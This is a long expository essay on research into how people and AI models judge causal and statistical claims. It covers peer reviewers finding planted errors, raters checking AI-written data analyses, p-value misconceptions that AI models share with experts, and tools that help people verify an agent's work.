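| Kinds of causal relationship drawn (0 to 4) | 1.68 | 2.44 | 2.40 |

The diagrams improved most. The four kinds of diagram showed a direct cause, a reversed cause, a third variable causing both, and a chain with several steps. The direct cause is the headline's claim, so a student could score 1 without finding an alternative explanation. The share of students who drew only one kind fell from 34% before the worksheet to zero afterwards. The critiques improved less, but the share of students who gave more than one good reason for doubt rose from 31% to 47%.

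The study had no control group, so it is uncertain how much of this gain came from the worksheet. All the students did the worksheet while taking a research methods course. The course hadn't yet covered correlational and experimental designs, but the students may have become more critical in general or improved by repeating the tasks.

The tests also contained no sound causal claims, so a student who had simply started criticizing every study would have got better scores. The summer camp lesson on useless drugs didn't have this problem, because it included a drug that worked, and the students still rated that drug highly afterwards. Seifert and colleagues acknowledge both problems with their tests. I would therefore treat the worksheet as a promising way to get people to produce alternatives, but there is no evidence yet that it helps them tell good causal claims from bad ones.

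### When the score and the comment disagree

Right after the worksheet, the students wrote better critiques but gave the same ratings as before. About half still rated the study's support for the causal claim above the middle of the scale, and a week later 37% did. One student gave a study the top score for quality and a middling score for support, then wrote that it was bad because it made causal claims. Another gave it 4 out of 5 on both scales and wrote that a correlational study can't determine cause.

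Seifert and colleagues suggest that these students took "support" to mean that the findings were consistent with the claim. On that reading, a 4 is reasonable, since we would expect music listeners to have better exam scores if music helped. The students could believe the findings were consistent with the claim and also know that other explanations would fit.

The same could happen on a form for rating AI analyses. If a developer kept the scores and discarded the comments, the second student's 4 would count as approval of an analysis that the student had correctly rejected. It would also make the rater look less skilled than they are. A form could avoid this by asking both "Do the numbers fit the claim?" and "What else could explain them?", and requiring a written answer to the second. This is an inference from the students' answers, and the study did not test such a form.

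Written answers take longer to collect, and someone has to score them. In this study, though, two researchers independently scored a tenth of the critiques and agreed almost completely.

### The opposite mistake

A written reason can also be a memorized phrase that the writer doesn't understand. Xiong and colleagues describe participants who seemed to have learned "correlation is not causation" this way, including one who denied that the chart showed any correlation.

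Stevens, Witkow and Isbell (2025), in *Improving the teaching of “correlation does not equal causation” in Introductory Psychology*, found a related misunderstanding in their own students. An exam question described a correlational study in which mood and social media use went together, and asked what could be concluded:

| Answer | Share of students |
|---|---|
| One causes the other, in a stated direction | 6% |
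| A causal relationship is possible in either direction (correct) | 63% |
| A causal relationship is not possible in either direction | 31% |

The students had learned not to jump to a causal conclusion, but almost a third went too far and ruled causation out. The share ranged from 23% to 46% across the five classes. This was a single multiple-choice question, and some students may have taken the answer ruling out causation to mean that no causal conclusion was possible, which would have been right.

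Stevens and colleagues suspect that the slogan "correlation does not imply causation" and the examples teachers use with it contribute to the problem. Teachers often use the correlation between ice cream and shark attacks, where nobody believes that one causes the other. The researchers recommend adding examples such as smoking and lung cancer, where the correlation did reflect a cause, and saying that correlation doesn't "guarantee" causation.

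A rater who makes this mistake raises false alarms. Suppose an agent writes that saved lists may reduce cancellations and that the company should run a randomized test to find out. That conclusion is sound, and if a rater flags it because "it's only a correlation", the company could end up not running a useful experiment.

Avoiding both mistakes depends on recognizing the study design, which can be difficult. In *Why Correlation Doesn't Imply Causation*, Willett (2023) taught students to draw causal diagrams and then tested them on both observational studies and experiments. The students struggled to tell the two apart, and extra instructions on how to do so didn't help. The most successful lesson included an explicit warning that people often misjudge observational studies, along with repeated reminders to consider the design. Afterwards, students gave the design more weight but still used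 their prior beliefs.

### Does being good with numbers help?

Numeracy helped people read the skin-cream table, where they had to divide. It seems to help only a little with a summarized correlation, where there is nothing to calculate. In *Numerate people are less likely to be biased by regular science reporting*, Perrin, Cho and colleagues (2025) gave college students news reports about correlational studies, including one that linked watching television to dementia.

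In the first study, with 200 students, numeracy had almost no correlation with how causally they read the reports (−0.08, which could be due to chance). Students who scored higher on an 11-question test of scientific reasoning read the reports less causally (−0.28). The second study asked 342 students a true-or-false question about whether the article said that television causes dementia, and how confident they were in their answer. On average, their confidence was 29 percentage points higher than their accuracy. More numerate students were slightly less overconfident (−0.12), and the correlation with scientific reasoning was again stronger (−0.28).

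Perrin and colleagues conclude that numerate people do better because they have acquired scientific reasoning skills. That may be true, but the data are correlational, and general ability or a better education could explain both the numeracy and the better performance. They also estimate that 70–75% of American adults would make a causal theory error on reports like these. I wouldn't rely much on that estimate, because it extrapolates from the students using national numeracy scores, and numeracy only weakly predicted the errors. Anyone hiring raters for causal claims would probably learn more from a short test of scientific reasoning than from a numeracy test, although a correlation of −0.28 leaves most of the differences between people unexplained.

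### Showing the missing comparison

Software can show raters a fairer comparison instead of asking them to imagine other explanations. *Using Counterfactuals to Improve Causal Inferences from Visualizations* (Borland, Wang and Gotz, 2024) describes a prototype called CoFact. When a user selects a group, such as customers who used saved lists, CoFact looks for people outside the group who are similar in other respects. It then charts the outcome for the selected group, the similar group and everyone outside the selection.

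With the saved-lists data, the selected group has 175 heavy users and 25 light users. A matching group of non-users would also have 175 heavy users, of whom 4% cancel, and 25 light users, of whom 12% cancel:

| Group | Cancelled |
|---|---|
| Used saved lists | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Similar customers who did not use them | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| All customers who did not use them | 80 of 800 (10%) |

An ordinary bar chart would show only the first and last rows. The middle row makes the problem obvious, even to a rater who has never thought about heavy users.

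There is some evidence that counterfactual charts help. Wang and colleagues summarize an experiment in which people who filtered data in simple charts tended to infer causes, and counterfactual charts partly corrected this tendency when the data didn't support a causal relationship. In a second experiment, adding the extra group to static charts also improved people's causal understanding. The researchers who developed the charts also tested them, so an independent test would be valuable.

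The main weakness is that CoFact can match people only on what the data contain. Borland and colleagues accept that the groups will be similar but never identical. If the company hadn't recorded how much customers use the app, CoFact might match them on age and country instead. The similar group would then probably cancel at close to 10%, and the chart would seem to confirm that the feature works. The same would happen if customers stopped using saved lists because they had already decided to leave. A rater who sees the gap disappear in such a chart therefore has a good reason to reject the causal claim, but a gap that remains isn't enough to accept it.

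### Summaries that say more than the study

So far the reader has at least had an accurate description of the findings. AI summaries can broaden them. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original abstracts and articles, and looked for three changes. Here they are applied to the saved-lists report:

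| Change | Original | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| A number becomes a general statement | 5% of feature users cancelled, against 10% of others | Feature users cancel less often |
| Past tense becomes present | Feature users cancelled less often | Feature users cancel less often |
| A description becomes advice | Feature users cancelled less often | Companies should promote the feature |

The effect was large for some models. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one of these broader kinds of statement, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the same abstracts. That number rose to 80 when the prompt asked ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies. Claude models stayed closest to the originals. In a separate comparison based on full medical articles, the odds of a broad statement were almost five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries experts had written for a medical journal's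 digest.

These models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. Peters and Chin-Yee also counted any broadened claim as an error without checking whether the evidence justified it, so some of those claims may well have been true.

The study measured what the models wrote but didn't test what readers understood. General statements could mislead readers because they are ambiguous. "Children like sweets" could mean some children, most or all. Someone who reads that "feature users cancel less often" can't tell whether the difference was 5 percentage points or 50, or whether it came from one company. Causal wording may also confuse readers, since Seifert and colleagues cite work in which people didn't consistently distinguish "might cause" from "associated with". A rater who sees the original numbers next to the summary can at least check whether the summary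 goes beyond them.

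## Journal reviewers and papers with planted errors

Most participants in the experiments on drugs, charts and correlations were students or members of the public. A company that wants its AI analyses checked could use experts instead, as scientific journals do. Before publishing a paper, a journal sends the manuscript to peer reviewers, who are usually researchers with skills similar to the authors'. They list the paper's faults and recommend whether to publish it. Reviewers often work from the manuscript alone, like a rater who gets an agent's report without the data or code.

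The *BMJ*, a general medical journal, tested its own reviewers. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three published reports of randomized trials. They chose trials on subjects that matter in every area of health care, such as medical records, so that reviewers wouldn't need specialist knowledge. The reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study, had three weeks for each one, and were not paid.

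*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analyzed which errors the 607 reviewers in the trial found. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. This small rise is partly due to weaker reviewers dropping out. Those who reviewed only the first paper found an average of 2.11 errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who continued.

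Reviewers most often caught biased randomization, where the method of assigning patients to groups isn't properly random. On each paper, more than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Schroter and colleagues warn editors especially about errors in a study's context, which reviewers tended to miss.

All the papers were poor enough that reviewers should have recommended rejection. Among reviewers without training, 24% didn't recommend rejecting the second paper. Not all of them wrongly accepted it, since reviewers could ask for major revisions instead. The trial included no sound papers, so it can't show how often reviewers would have raised a false alarm.

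### What training added

After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a full-day workshop on how to appraise a randomized trial. Another group received a package on the same topic to study at home, and a control group got no training.

| | No training | Workshop | Home package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found in the second paper | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Major errors found in the third paper | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |
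| Share who recommended rejecting the second paper | 76% | 84% | 92% |

Training helped reviewers find up to one more error out of nine in the second paper, two to three months later. About four in five of the trained reviewers had expected their reviews to improve. But the largest gain in review quality was 0.29 on a scale from 1 to 5, less than the 0.4 that the researchers had decided in advance would matter to an editor. The trial included no sound papers, so the trained reviewers' higher rejection rates may only reflect a greater readiness to reject.

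Reviewers received the third paper about six months after the second. By then the differences in errors found were smaller and no longer statistically significant after adjustments, and Schroter and colleagues concluded that the evidence of a benefit had disappeared.

*What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023), a review of 10 randomized trials by the medical evidence organization Cochrane, found that training may have little or no effect on the quality of reviews. Only one trial in its analysis measured error detection. Among the 418 reviewers in that trial, those with training found an average of 3.25 out of nine errors and those without found 2.7, a difference of 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.90).

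These figures match those in the third *BMJ* paper if its two trained groups are combined. So the benefit may have lasted, although Cochrane has little confidence in the estimate. The trained reviewers still missed almost two-thirds of the major errors.

A tool that makes reviewers answer specific questions can help much more. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) recruited 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a randomized trial. Each completed an online training module and then assessed one real manuscript with a checklist tool. They had to check whether the manuscript contained particular details, such as how the researchers had assigned patients to groups. They also had to compare the trial's main outcome with the one in the public register, where researchers record their plans. A mismatch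 could mean that the researchers had chosen what to report after seeing the results.

The researchers compared these answers with the journals' reviews of the same manuscripts. Two experienced assessors had decided what was missing or changed in each manuscript.

| | Missing details caught | False alarms about details | Changed outcomes caught | False alarms about outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
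| Novices with the tool | 86% | 39% | 61% | 23% |
| Usual journal review | 20% | 23% | 11% | 2% |

The novices caught far more problems but also raised more false alarms. For missing details, their catch rate minus their false-alarm rate was 47 percentage points, compared with about zero for the usual reviewers. The comparison is a little unfair because the usual reviewers didn't have to comment on every item and may have noticed gaps they didn't mention. Checking whether information is present, as the tool does, is also easier than judging whether an analysis is right.

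A plain reminder seems to help much less. Cochrane found two trials in which journals emailed reviewers reminders about reporting checklists, and the papers hardly became more complete. For AI-written analyses, a form with the question "Which outcome was named in the plan, and which one is used in the report?" would probably work better than telling raters to watch for selective reporting, as long as they can see the plan.

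### Did the reviewers stop early or run out of time?

A reviewer who finds three fatal flaws in a paper doesn't need to look for a fourth. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, recalls that in an earlier *BMJ* test with eight planted errors, she listed three fatal flaws and offered a fuller review, which the editors never requested. That review would score three out of eight on a count of errors, although it gave the journal enough reason to reject the paper.

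Schroter and colleagues accept that some of their reviewers may have stopped early too, so the average of 2.58 probably understates what reviewers could have found. But stopping early can't easily explain why those who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors, since they had more reason to keep looking.

A rater who only has to approve or reject an analysis can stop at the first fatal flaw. But if an agent is going to revise the analysis, the rater needs to find the other flaws too, or the agent may fix only the one the rater reported and return a report that is still wrong.

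Lack of time may also explain why reviewers missed errors. According to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis of trials, *BMJ* reviewers with training spent an average of 117 minutes on a paper, and those without spent 109. That is a lot of time for unpaid work, but probably too little to check every number. The artificial setting could also have made reviewers more or less careful. Some discovered that the papers came from published articles. A few of these reviewers assumed that the papers must be good, while others realized what was going on and looked harder.

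Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, gave participants no reason to stop early. They asked 260 people, half of them medical students, to search the tables and figures of a real article for discrepancies, meaning statements that could not both be true. The article, about stem-cell treatment for heart failure, contained 39 discrepancies. One was a figure of 18.1% for a group of 200 patients, which is impossible because each patient is 0.5% of the group. Another was a value that fell from 1,546 to 1,539, a change the article gave as −29.3 instead of −7.

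The readers missed 95% of the discrepancies, and 62% of the readers found none. Readers who spent longer or had published more did only slightly better (correlations of 0.22 and 0.13). Even those who had published research and spent at least the typical 20 minutes found only 11.5% of the discrepancies.

These errors were all visible in the report, and readers could have confirmed many of them with a calculator. When Cole and colleagues asked afterwards, only 30% of the readers described looking for discrepancies in both of the main tables. Many had instead been comparing the two groups of patients or thinking about the conclusions. Software, including AI reviewers, is better suited to checking every sum.

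### How much do several reviewers add?

Journals rarely rely on one reviewer, and two people may find different errors. In the *BMJ* figures, a reviewer finds 2.58 of nine errors on average, which means a 29% chance of catching an average error and a 71% chance of missing it. If reviewers miss errors independently and all errors are equally hard, the chance that k reviewers all miss an error is 0.71^k. For three reviewers that is 36%, so together they would find roughly 64% of the errors, or 5.7 of the nine.

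But the errors were not equally hard. Suppose instead that 60% of reviewers catch each of three easy errors and 13% catch each of six hard ones. The average for one reviewer is still 2.58, but each extra reviewer now adds less, because they often find the same easy errors:

| Reviewers | Errors found if all are equally hard | Errors found if three are easy and six are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
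| 2 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 7.3 | 6.0 |

Both columns still assume that reviewers miss any given error independently of one another. That assumption fails if an editor picks reviewers with the same training and the same blind spots.

The simplest calculation can be far off. Readers of the stem-cell article had, on average, a 4.7% chance of spotting a discrepancy. If all the discrepancies had been equally hard to spot, the chance of 260 independent readers all missing a particular one would have been about 4 in a million. Yet none of them noticed that the article implied a patient had a score of −24.8 on a scale of heart-failure symptoms that has no negative values.

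Reviewers also differ from each other. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on peer review and predatory publishers, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors around the average of 2.58. The standard deviation would be about 1.4 if every reviewer had the same 29% chance of finding each error, so some reviewers were much better or more diligent than others. This doesn't lower the average for a panel picked at random, but one panel may find many more errors than another of the same size.

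Adding reviewers also adds false alarms. Take the rater from the earlier example, who flags 60% of flawed analyses and 20% of sound ones, and suppose that three such raters work independently:

| Rule | Flawed analyses flagged | Sound analyses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 60% | 20% |
| Flag if any of three raters objects | 94% | 49% |
| Flag if at least two of three object | 65% | 10% |

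If one rater's objection is enough to flag an analysis, the raters catch almost every flaw but also flag half of the sound work. Requiring a majority vote mainly reduces false alarms. A company that can cheaply recheck flagged analyses should probably let a single objection flag an analysis.

Real panels don't seem to do as well as these calculations suggest. In the checklist study, a problem counted as caught if any of a manuscript's usual reviewers commented on it, yet they caught only 20% of the missing details and 11% of the changed outcomes. An extra review may still help. In a trial reported by Cobo, 43% of papers that got an additional review improved, compared with 20% of papers that got only the conventional ones. The difference in average quality was less certain. When the researchers compared the groups as originally assigned, it could have been due to chance.

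### Confusing a precise average with a predictable outcome

Finding errors is only part of the job, because a reader can also misunderstand a correct result. In an invented trial, for example, customers with saved lists spend an average of 104 minutes a week in the app and customers without them spend 100. Individual customers vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 40 minutes.

The standard error of an average, which measures its precision, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. With 10,000 customers in each group, that is 40/100 = 0.4 minutes, so each average has a 95% margin of about 0.8 minutes on either side. A chart of the averages with these margins would show two clearly separate groups.

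If you pick one customer at random from each group and usage follows a bell curve, the one with saved lists will have spent more time in the app only about 53% of the time. With a million customers in each group, the margins of error would be ten times narrower, but the 53% would stay the same. The feature has a real effect, but the company can use it to predict almost nothing about what any one customer will do.

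Zhang, Heck and colleagues found in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* that experts confuse the precision of an average with how much individual outcomes vary. In three randomized experiments, medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty saw the same findings in different charts. Some charts showed only the precision of the averages, some only the variation in individual outcomes, and some both. People who saw only the precision, which is what scientific charts usually show, overestimated the treatment effects.

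On average, showing both made their judgments more accurate without changing their other impressions of the results. An AI agent that has the data can easily plot the individual outcomes behind the averages. This matters most for large company datasets, where even a trivial effect can have a very narrow margin of error.

### Treating p = 0.05 as a cliff

Many researchers also treat a p-value just below 0.05 as proof of an effect and one just above it as proof that there is none. Blakeley McShane and David Gal tested this with statisticians and with researchers in fields such as medicine, psychology and economics. In *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania* (2025), McShane, Gal and Duhachek summarize those studies and put the same questions to AI models.

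One question described a trial in which cancer patients in group A lived an average of 8.2 months after diagnosis and patients in group B lived 7.5 months. Respondents had to say which group had lived longer on average, and one version of the question was explicitly limited to the patients in the study. The answer is A whatever the p-value, but researchers were much more likely to answer correctly when the p-value was below 0.05. Statisticians made the same mistake somewhat less often.

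In another question, 52% of patients recovered with drug A and 44% with drug B. Researchers had to say whether a new patient would be more likely to recover with A. If nothing else is known about the drugs, the probability that A is better is roughly 1 − p/2, which is 97.55% for p = 0.049, 97.45% for p = 0.051, and still 87% for p = 0.26. Researchers again favored A much more often when p was below 0.05. When p was above 0.05, they did better if asked which drug they would recommend, so asking raters what they would do may get more sensible answers than asking whether an effect exists.

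No trial gives certainty, so someone could defend answering "it cannot be determined" to the prediction question at p = 0.049 as well as above 0.05. That defense therefore can't justify a sudden change of answer at 0.05.

Even people who teach statistics can misread p-values. McShane and colleagues describe an older study that gave psychologists and students six false statements about a p-value of 0.01. Only 6 of the 30 psychologists who taught statistics recognized all six as false, compared with 4 of the 39 who didn't teach it and none of the 44 students.

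Treating p = 0.05 as a cliff also makes compatible results look contradictory. Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* (2025) gives the example of a study with p = 0.005 and a repeat with p = 0.19. If both studies are the same size and point in the same direction, a test of the difference between them gives a p-value of about 0.29, which is little evidence of a conflict. If a rater reruns an agent on new data and the result is no longer significant, that alone doesn't show that the first analysis was wrong. The same caution applies to the *BMJ* training results, where the trained reviewers were still ahead on the third paper although the difference was no longer significant.

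### When the AI model makes the same mistake

McShane and colleagues put these questions to 12 models in August and September 2024, and later to OpenAI's o3-mini, an early reasoning model. They ran each version 100 times. In some runs they added a warning from the American Statistical Association against basing conclusions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. The table shows how often some of the models chose drug A in the prediction question:

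| Model | p = 0.049 | p = 0.051 | p = 0.051 with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4o | 100 | 31 | 10 |
| ChatGPT 4o Mini | 100 | 99 | 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100 | 100 | 17 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 0 | 37 |

Most models' answers changed abruptly at the significance threshold, and the warning usually made this worse. The researchers suspect that mentioning thresholds drew the models' attention to them. With the warning, Gemini 1.5 Pro stopped choosing drug A even at p = 0.01, so its answers no longer changed at the threshold, but they were all wrong.

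The models did better on other questions. When the cancer question was explicitly limited to the patients in the study, most models almost always answered correctly. Without that limit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 100 correct answers at p = 0.049 to none at p = 0.051. Several models also consistently recommended drug A whether p was above or below 0.05.

McShane and colleagues doubt that larger models trained in the same way will improve, because they learn from text in which people make this mistake. That guess is based on models that are now about two years old, and someone would have to put the same questions to current models to test it. The results do show that a model can pick up a statistical misconception common among experts.

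Such a shared mistake is hard for a rater to catch. Suppose that in a randomized test, 5% of customers with saved lists cancelled and 6% of those without did, with p = 0.051. An agent analyzes the test and writes that the feature "has no effect on cancellations". A rater who thinks the same way will approve that sentence, and so will three such raters, because their misses are not independent. A second AI model may also agree. A company could look for this problem by planting a few such reports among those its raters check.

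## Marketing professionals and analysts checking AI-written analyses

Unlike the *BMJ* reviewers, a manager who asks an AI agent why sales rose usually doesn't know how to appraise a trial, but does know the business, which might be enough to spot a bad analysis. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) tested this with 10 people in marketing, sales or business development who used marketing data at least once a month and had never worked in programming or data science.

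The participants read eight AI-written analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from a hypothetical TV company. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, wrote and ran the code, then described its methods and results in plain language. Virk and Liu corrected any description that didn't match the code and showed the participants only the descriptions.

The researchers took several steps to make participants look for mistakes. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often made mistakes, some of them hard to notice. Participants first had to restate the AI's methods in their own words. They earned $8, and the three who did best got another $6.

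Each analysis had at least one flaw that the researchers had identified. Here are six of them:

| Task for the AI | Flaw in its answer |
|---|---|
| Choose the model that best predicts sales | Judged the models by a number that is hard to interpret |
| Find the best level for everything that drives sales | Also "optimized" the competition's online advertising |
| Estimate the gain from the best price between $800 and $1,200 | Tested only $1,000 |
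| Explain sales growth that lasts several weeks | Ignored the delay between marketing and sales |
| Explain sudden peaks in sales | Ignored holidays |
| Estimate how promotions and discounts affect sales | Ignored diminishing returns |

The AI reported only the mean squared error, about 134 million, which is hard to interpret. Its square root, about 11,600, is roughly how far a typical prediction was from actual sales. A manager could have compared that figure with average sales.

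Participants didn't consistently find any of the flaws. Only one of the ten noticed many of them, and all ten missed some that could have led to a bad decision.

### The missing holidays and the single price

Most participants didn't notice that the AI had left out holidays when it explained the sales peaks. A holiday can easily be a confounder, because companies often advertise more when people would buy more anyway. Suppose a company normally sells 1,000 TVs a week, then doubles its advertising before Christmas and sells 2,000. An analysis that includes advertising but not Christmas will attribute all 1,000 extra sales to the advertising.

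The data cover only 27 weeks, so each annual holiday appears at most once. The AI couldn't have compared a Christmas with heavy advertising to one without, but it could have mentioned Christmas as a possible explanation. Noticing this omission requires no knowledge of statistics, and people in marketing surely know that holidays affect sales. Virk and Liu think the participants struggled to apply what they knew to an unfamiliar technical text.

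The price flaw was easier to spot, and five of the ten participants found it. The question was how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200. The AI tested only $1,000, so its analysis couldn't show whether $850 or $1,150 would have been better.

Holidays could also distort a test of the whole range if the company had mostly cut prices around them. A rater who notices the single price and gets a corrected answer could still approve an unsupported claim about the effect of a price cut.

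A reader can find the price flaw by comparing the answer with the question, but nothing in the text points to the missing holidays. Virk and Liu found more generally that participants flagged explicit faults more often than omissions. When the AI had to add variables that would help predict sales, no participant named one it had left out.

The participants could still criticize technical work, and 72% of the 79 flaws they identified involved technical content. But some of their objections were wrong, such as one manager's view that the AI should use more data to test a model than to build it. The study can't show how often they would have rejected good work, because every analysis in it had a flaw.

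Some of the "missed" flaws are also debatable. All ten participants accepted the AI's choice to look for the best advertising levels only within the range of past spending. Virk and Liu count this as a flaw, since spending more than ever before is an obvious strategy. A statistician might defend the AI's choice, because the data contain no information about what happens at higher levels.

### Clearer steps and technical alternatives

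Virk and Liu suspected that people overlook an AI's decisions because the decisions are buried in paragraphs or because people can't think of other options. For a second survey, they generated new analyses and split each into clearly separated steps. They recruited 18 more people, who each read four analyses in this format and four that also listed two alternatives for each step.

| Format | Noticed that the AI tested only one price |
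|---|---|
| Ordinary text (first survey) | 5 of 10 |
| Separate steps | 8 of 9 |
| Separate steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

The difference between eight out of nine and either other group's result could be due to chance (p is about 0.14 and 0.13). This was the only flaw for which separate steps made a substantial difference, so it is the best result from many comparisons. The first group had also read a different AI-written answer.

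The alternatives were mostly other statistical methods, such as support vector regression, which a marketing manager can't easily assess. In earlier experiments, the alternatives that weakened causal illusions were other causes. Still, on four tasks, including the one about sales peaks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws. Those flaws had little to do with the alternatives, so seeing alternatives may have just made people think harder. Each group had only nine people, so this is weak evidence.

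The model is also old, and a current one would probably test the whole price range, so the study doesn't reliably show how often AI analyses contain such flaws. It is better evidence of what people overlook, although they might notice more in their own company's data. But Virk and Liu kept coding errors out of the test, and an ordinary AI report may also contain errors that a manager can't see from the text.

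### Analysts with the code and the data

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) gave participants much more information. The 22 participants, employees of a large software company who had experience with data analysis, could see the AI's explanation, its code, the original data, a table for each major step, and charts summarizing the columns. The answers came from OpenAI's Code Interpreter in 2023, so the AI's mistakes are now mainly of historical interest.

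In 41 of the 52 checks that the researchers observed, participants began by examining the procedure the AI had followed. After noticing a possible problem, they often turned to the data to see whether the result made sense.

For a question about the five top-rated Nivea products, the AI included the brand "Nivea" but missed "Nivea Men". One participant discovered the omission by looking through the data. Another noticed that a list of Bollywood movies included *Jurassic World*. In both cases the code ran without trouble, and people found the mistake by comparing the result with the data or with what they already knew.

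One participant's check was much weaker than it looked. The AI had counted how many units customers had returned, when the question was about the number of different products. The participant used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should be, then approved the result because it matched. Since the expected answer came from the AI's own method, the match was no evidence that the method was right.

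In another task, a participant wanted to see whether the percentages added up to 100. According to Gu and colleagues, the AI had calculated them so that they added up to 100 across languages instead of across genres. A rater who checked only a total across languages could have missed the error.

The researchers list the steps in every check, which allows a rough comparison. Participants noticed a possible problem in 28 of the 39 checks of flawed analyses (72%), but also in 6 of the 13 checks of sound ones (46%). These suspicions could be about the wrong thing, and participants could dismiss them after looking further, so their final judgments may have been better or worse than these figures suggest.

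Participants often noticed errors faster when the AI had stated its assumptions. In a hotel dataset, for example, it stated its assumption that a column named "2021" contained each hotel's rank in that year, and two participants realized this was wrong. Asking an agent to list its assumptions takes almost no effort and gives the rater something specific to check.

All these tasks involved operations such as filtering, counting and averaging. With the same access, a rater could check whether 5% of saved-lists users cancelled. The study didn't test whether people would notice a confounder or a misleading p-value.

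### Tools that show where a number came from

Newer tools try to give people this kind of access without making them read code. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a chatbot reporting that 31.3% of an online shop's users "abandon their sessions" between adding an item to the cart and starting to check out. A reader can't tell whether that means 31.3% of all users or of those who added something to the cart.

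In the researchers' prototype, the reader can hover over the number to see the steps behind it. The system selected mobile visitors from South Africa, of whom 67.3% added an item to the cart and 36% reached the checkout. The difference is 31.3% of all these visitors, but about 47% (31.3/67.3) of those who had added an item gave up. A manager who read 31.3% as the share of this smaller group would seriously underestimate the problem.

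Law and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 90 people, that compared these citations to code and to no explanation. In the first, every claim was correct, and people rated the claims as more accurate with citations than with no explanation. In the second, some claims contained planted errors, and people rated those claims as less accurate with citations than with code or no explanation.

The lower ratings for incorrect claims suggest that citations helped people tell correct claims from incorrect ones. Any reassuring feature might have raised the ratings for correct claims. However, a citation can confirm that 31.3% is the right number but can't show why people left, and the experiments covered only descriptions of the data, such as percentages.

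When scientists use an agent on their own data, they may want to see more than steps and numbers. Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, observed ten scientists who study how cells are arranged in tissue. They used Claude Science, Anthropic's workbench for scientific analysis, for about an hour each. The researchers counted the moments when participants consulted different sources to check the agent's work:

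| Source | Moments |
|---|---|
| Images of the tissue | 101 |
| The agent's explanation | 50 |
| Plots and tables | 33 |
| Code | 31 |
| Comments from a built-in AI reviewer | 18 |

All ten said they would not trust a result they couldn't see, even with a full explanation and the code. Four opened the data in a separate image viewer so they could zoom in and adjust the contrast. One suspected an error in the agent's result, compared the result with the original image, and found that the agent was right. Of the 18 looks at the AI reviewer's comments, 13 were just glances.

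Seeing the evidence didn't always lead to the right conclusion. In one case, the agent used an unsuitable method to draw cell boundaries, which made some cells look unusually large. The agent flagged these cells, but a scientist who looked at them decided they were normal for that tissue. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same scientist named large cells as a reason to question a result.

Managers have no picture that shows why a customer cancelled, so causal claims about customers are harder to check by looking than cell boundaries, which biologists can compare with a picture of the cell.

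Eight of the ten scientists also had trouble following what the agent was doing while it worked. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes a possible remedy, an Excel add-in that makes the agent pause after each step. The add-in explains the step in plain language, highlights the affected cells, and lets the user change the step without starting over. Eight people tried it in an early study meant to guide the design.

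Neither that study nor the one with the biologists measured how many errors people caught. A better test would randomly assign people to different tools and give them both sound and flawed analyses. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) used this design for grade-school math, with four explanation formats and 125 students in the final analysis. Researchers could use the same design to test how well people check causal claims.

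### A contract written before the analysis

These tools help people inspect an analysis after the AI has done it. Ashton proposes that analysts write an "Analysis Contract" beforehand to deal with some problems in advance. The case of the state that changed its reading test shows how this would work.

Suppose thirty school districts adopt a new reading program in 2023. An analyst asks an AI for an interrupted time series, a method that extends the trend from before a change and checks whether later results depart from it. The share of proficient pupils was 60%, 61% and 62% in the three years before the program, and then 70%. The trend predicts 63%, so the estimated gain is 7 percentage points.

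But the state's new test started in the same year, with a different scale and a different threshold for "proficient". If the new threshold is easier to reach, the whole gain could come from the change of test.

The contract has three parts, which the analyst completes before the AI runs anything:

1. **What the method needs.** Here, the state must measure reading in the same way throughout, and the analyst must consider what else changed at the same time. Failing some requirements means "stop": the analyst has to get different data, choose another method, or give up the causal claim. Others call for extra checks, or lead to further requirements for a particular study design.
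2. **Whether the data provide it.** The analyst finds out where the data came from, looks for changes in definitions, and plots the raw numbers.
3. **What would count against the result.** The analyst chooses one main analysis, says which findings would make it untrustworthy, and commits to reporting every specification tried. The analyst also discloses whether the team has a stake in the outcome.

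In the reading example, the first part would make the analyst ask whether the test had changed, and the second would have them check the documentation. A plot of the 30 districts wouldn't be enough, because either an effective program or an easier test could produce a jump in 2023. Scores from districts that took the new test without adopting the program would help. If those also rose by 7 points more than expected, the program probably didn't cause the gain.

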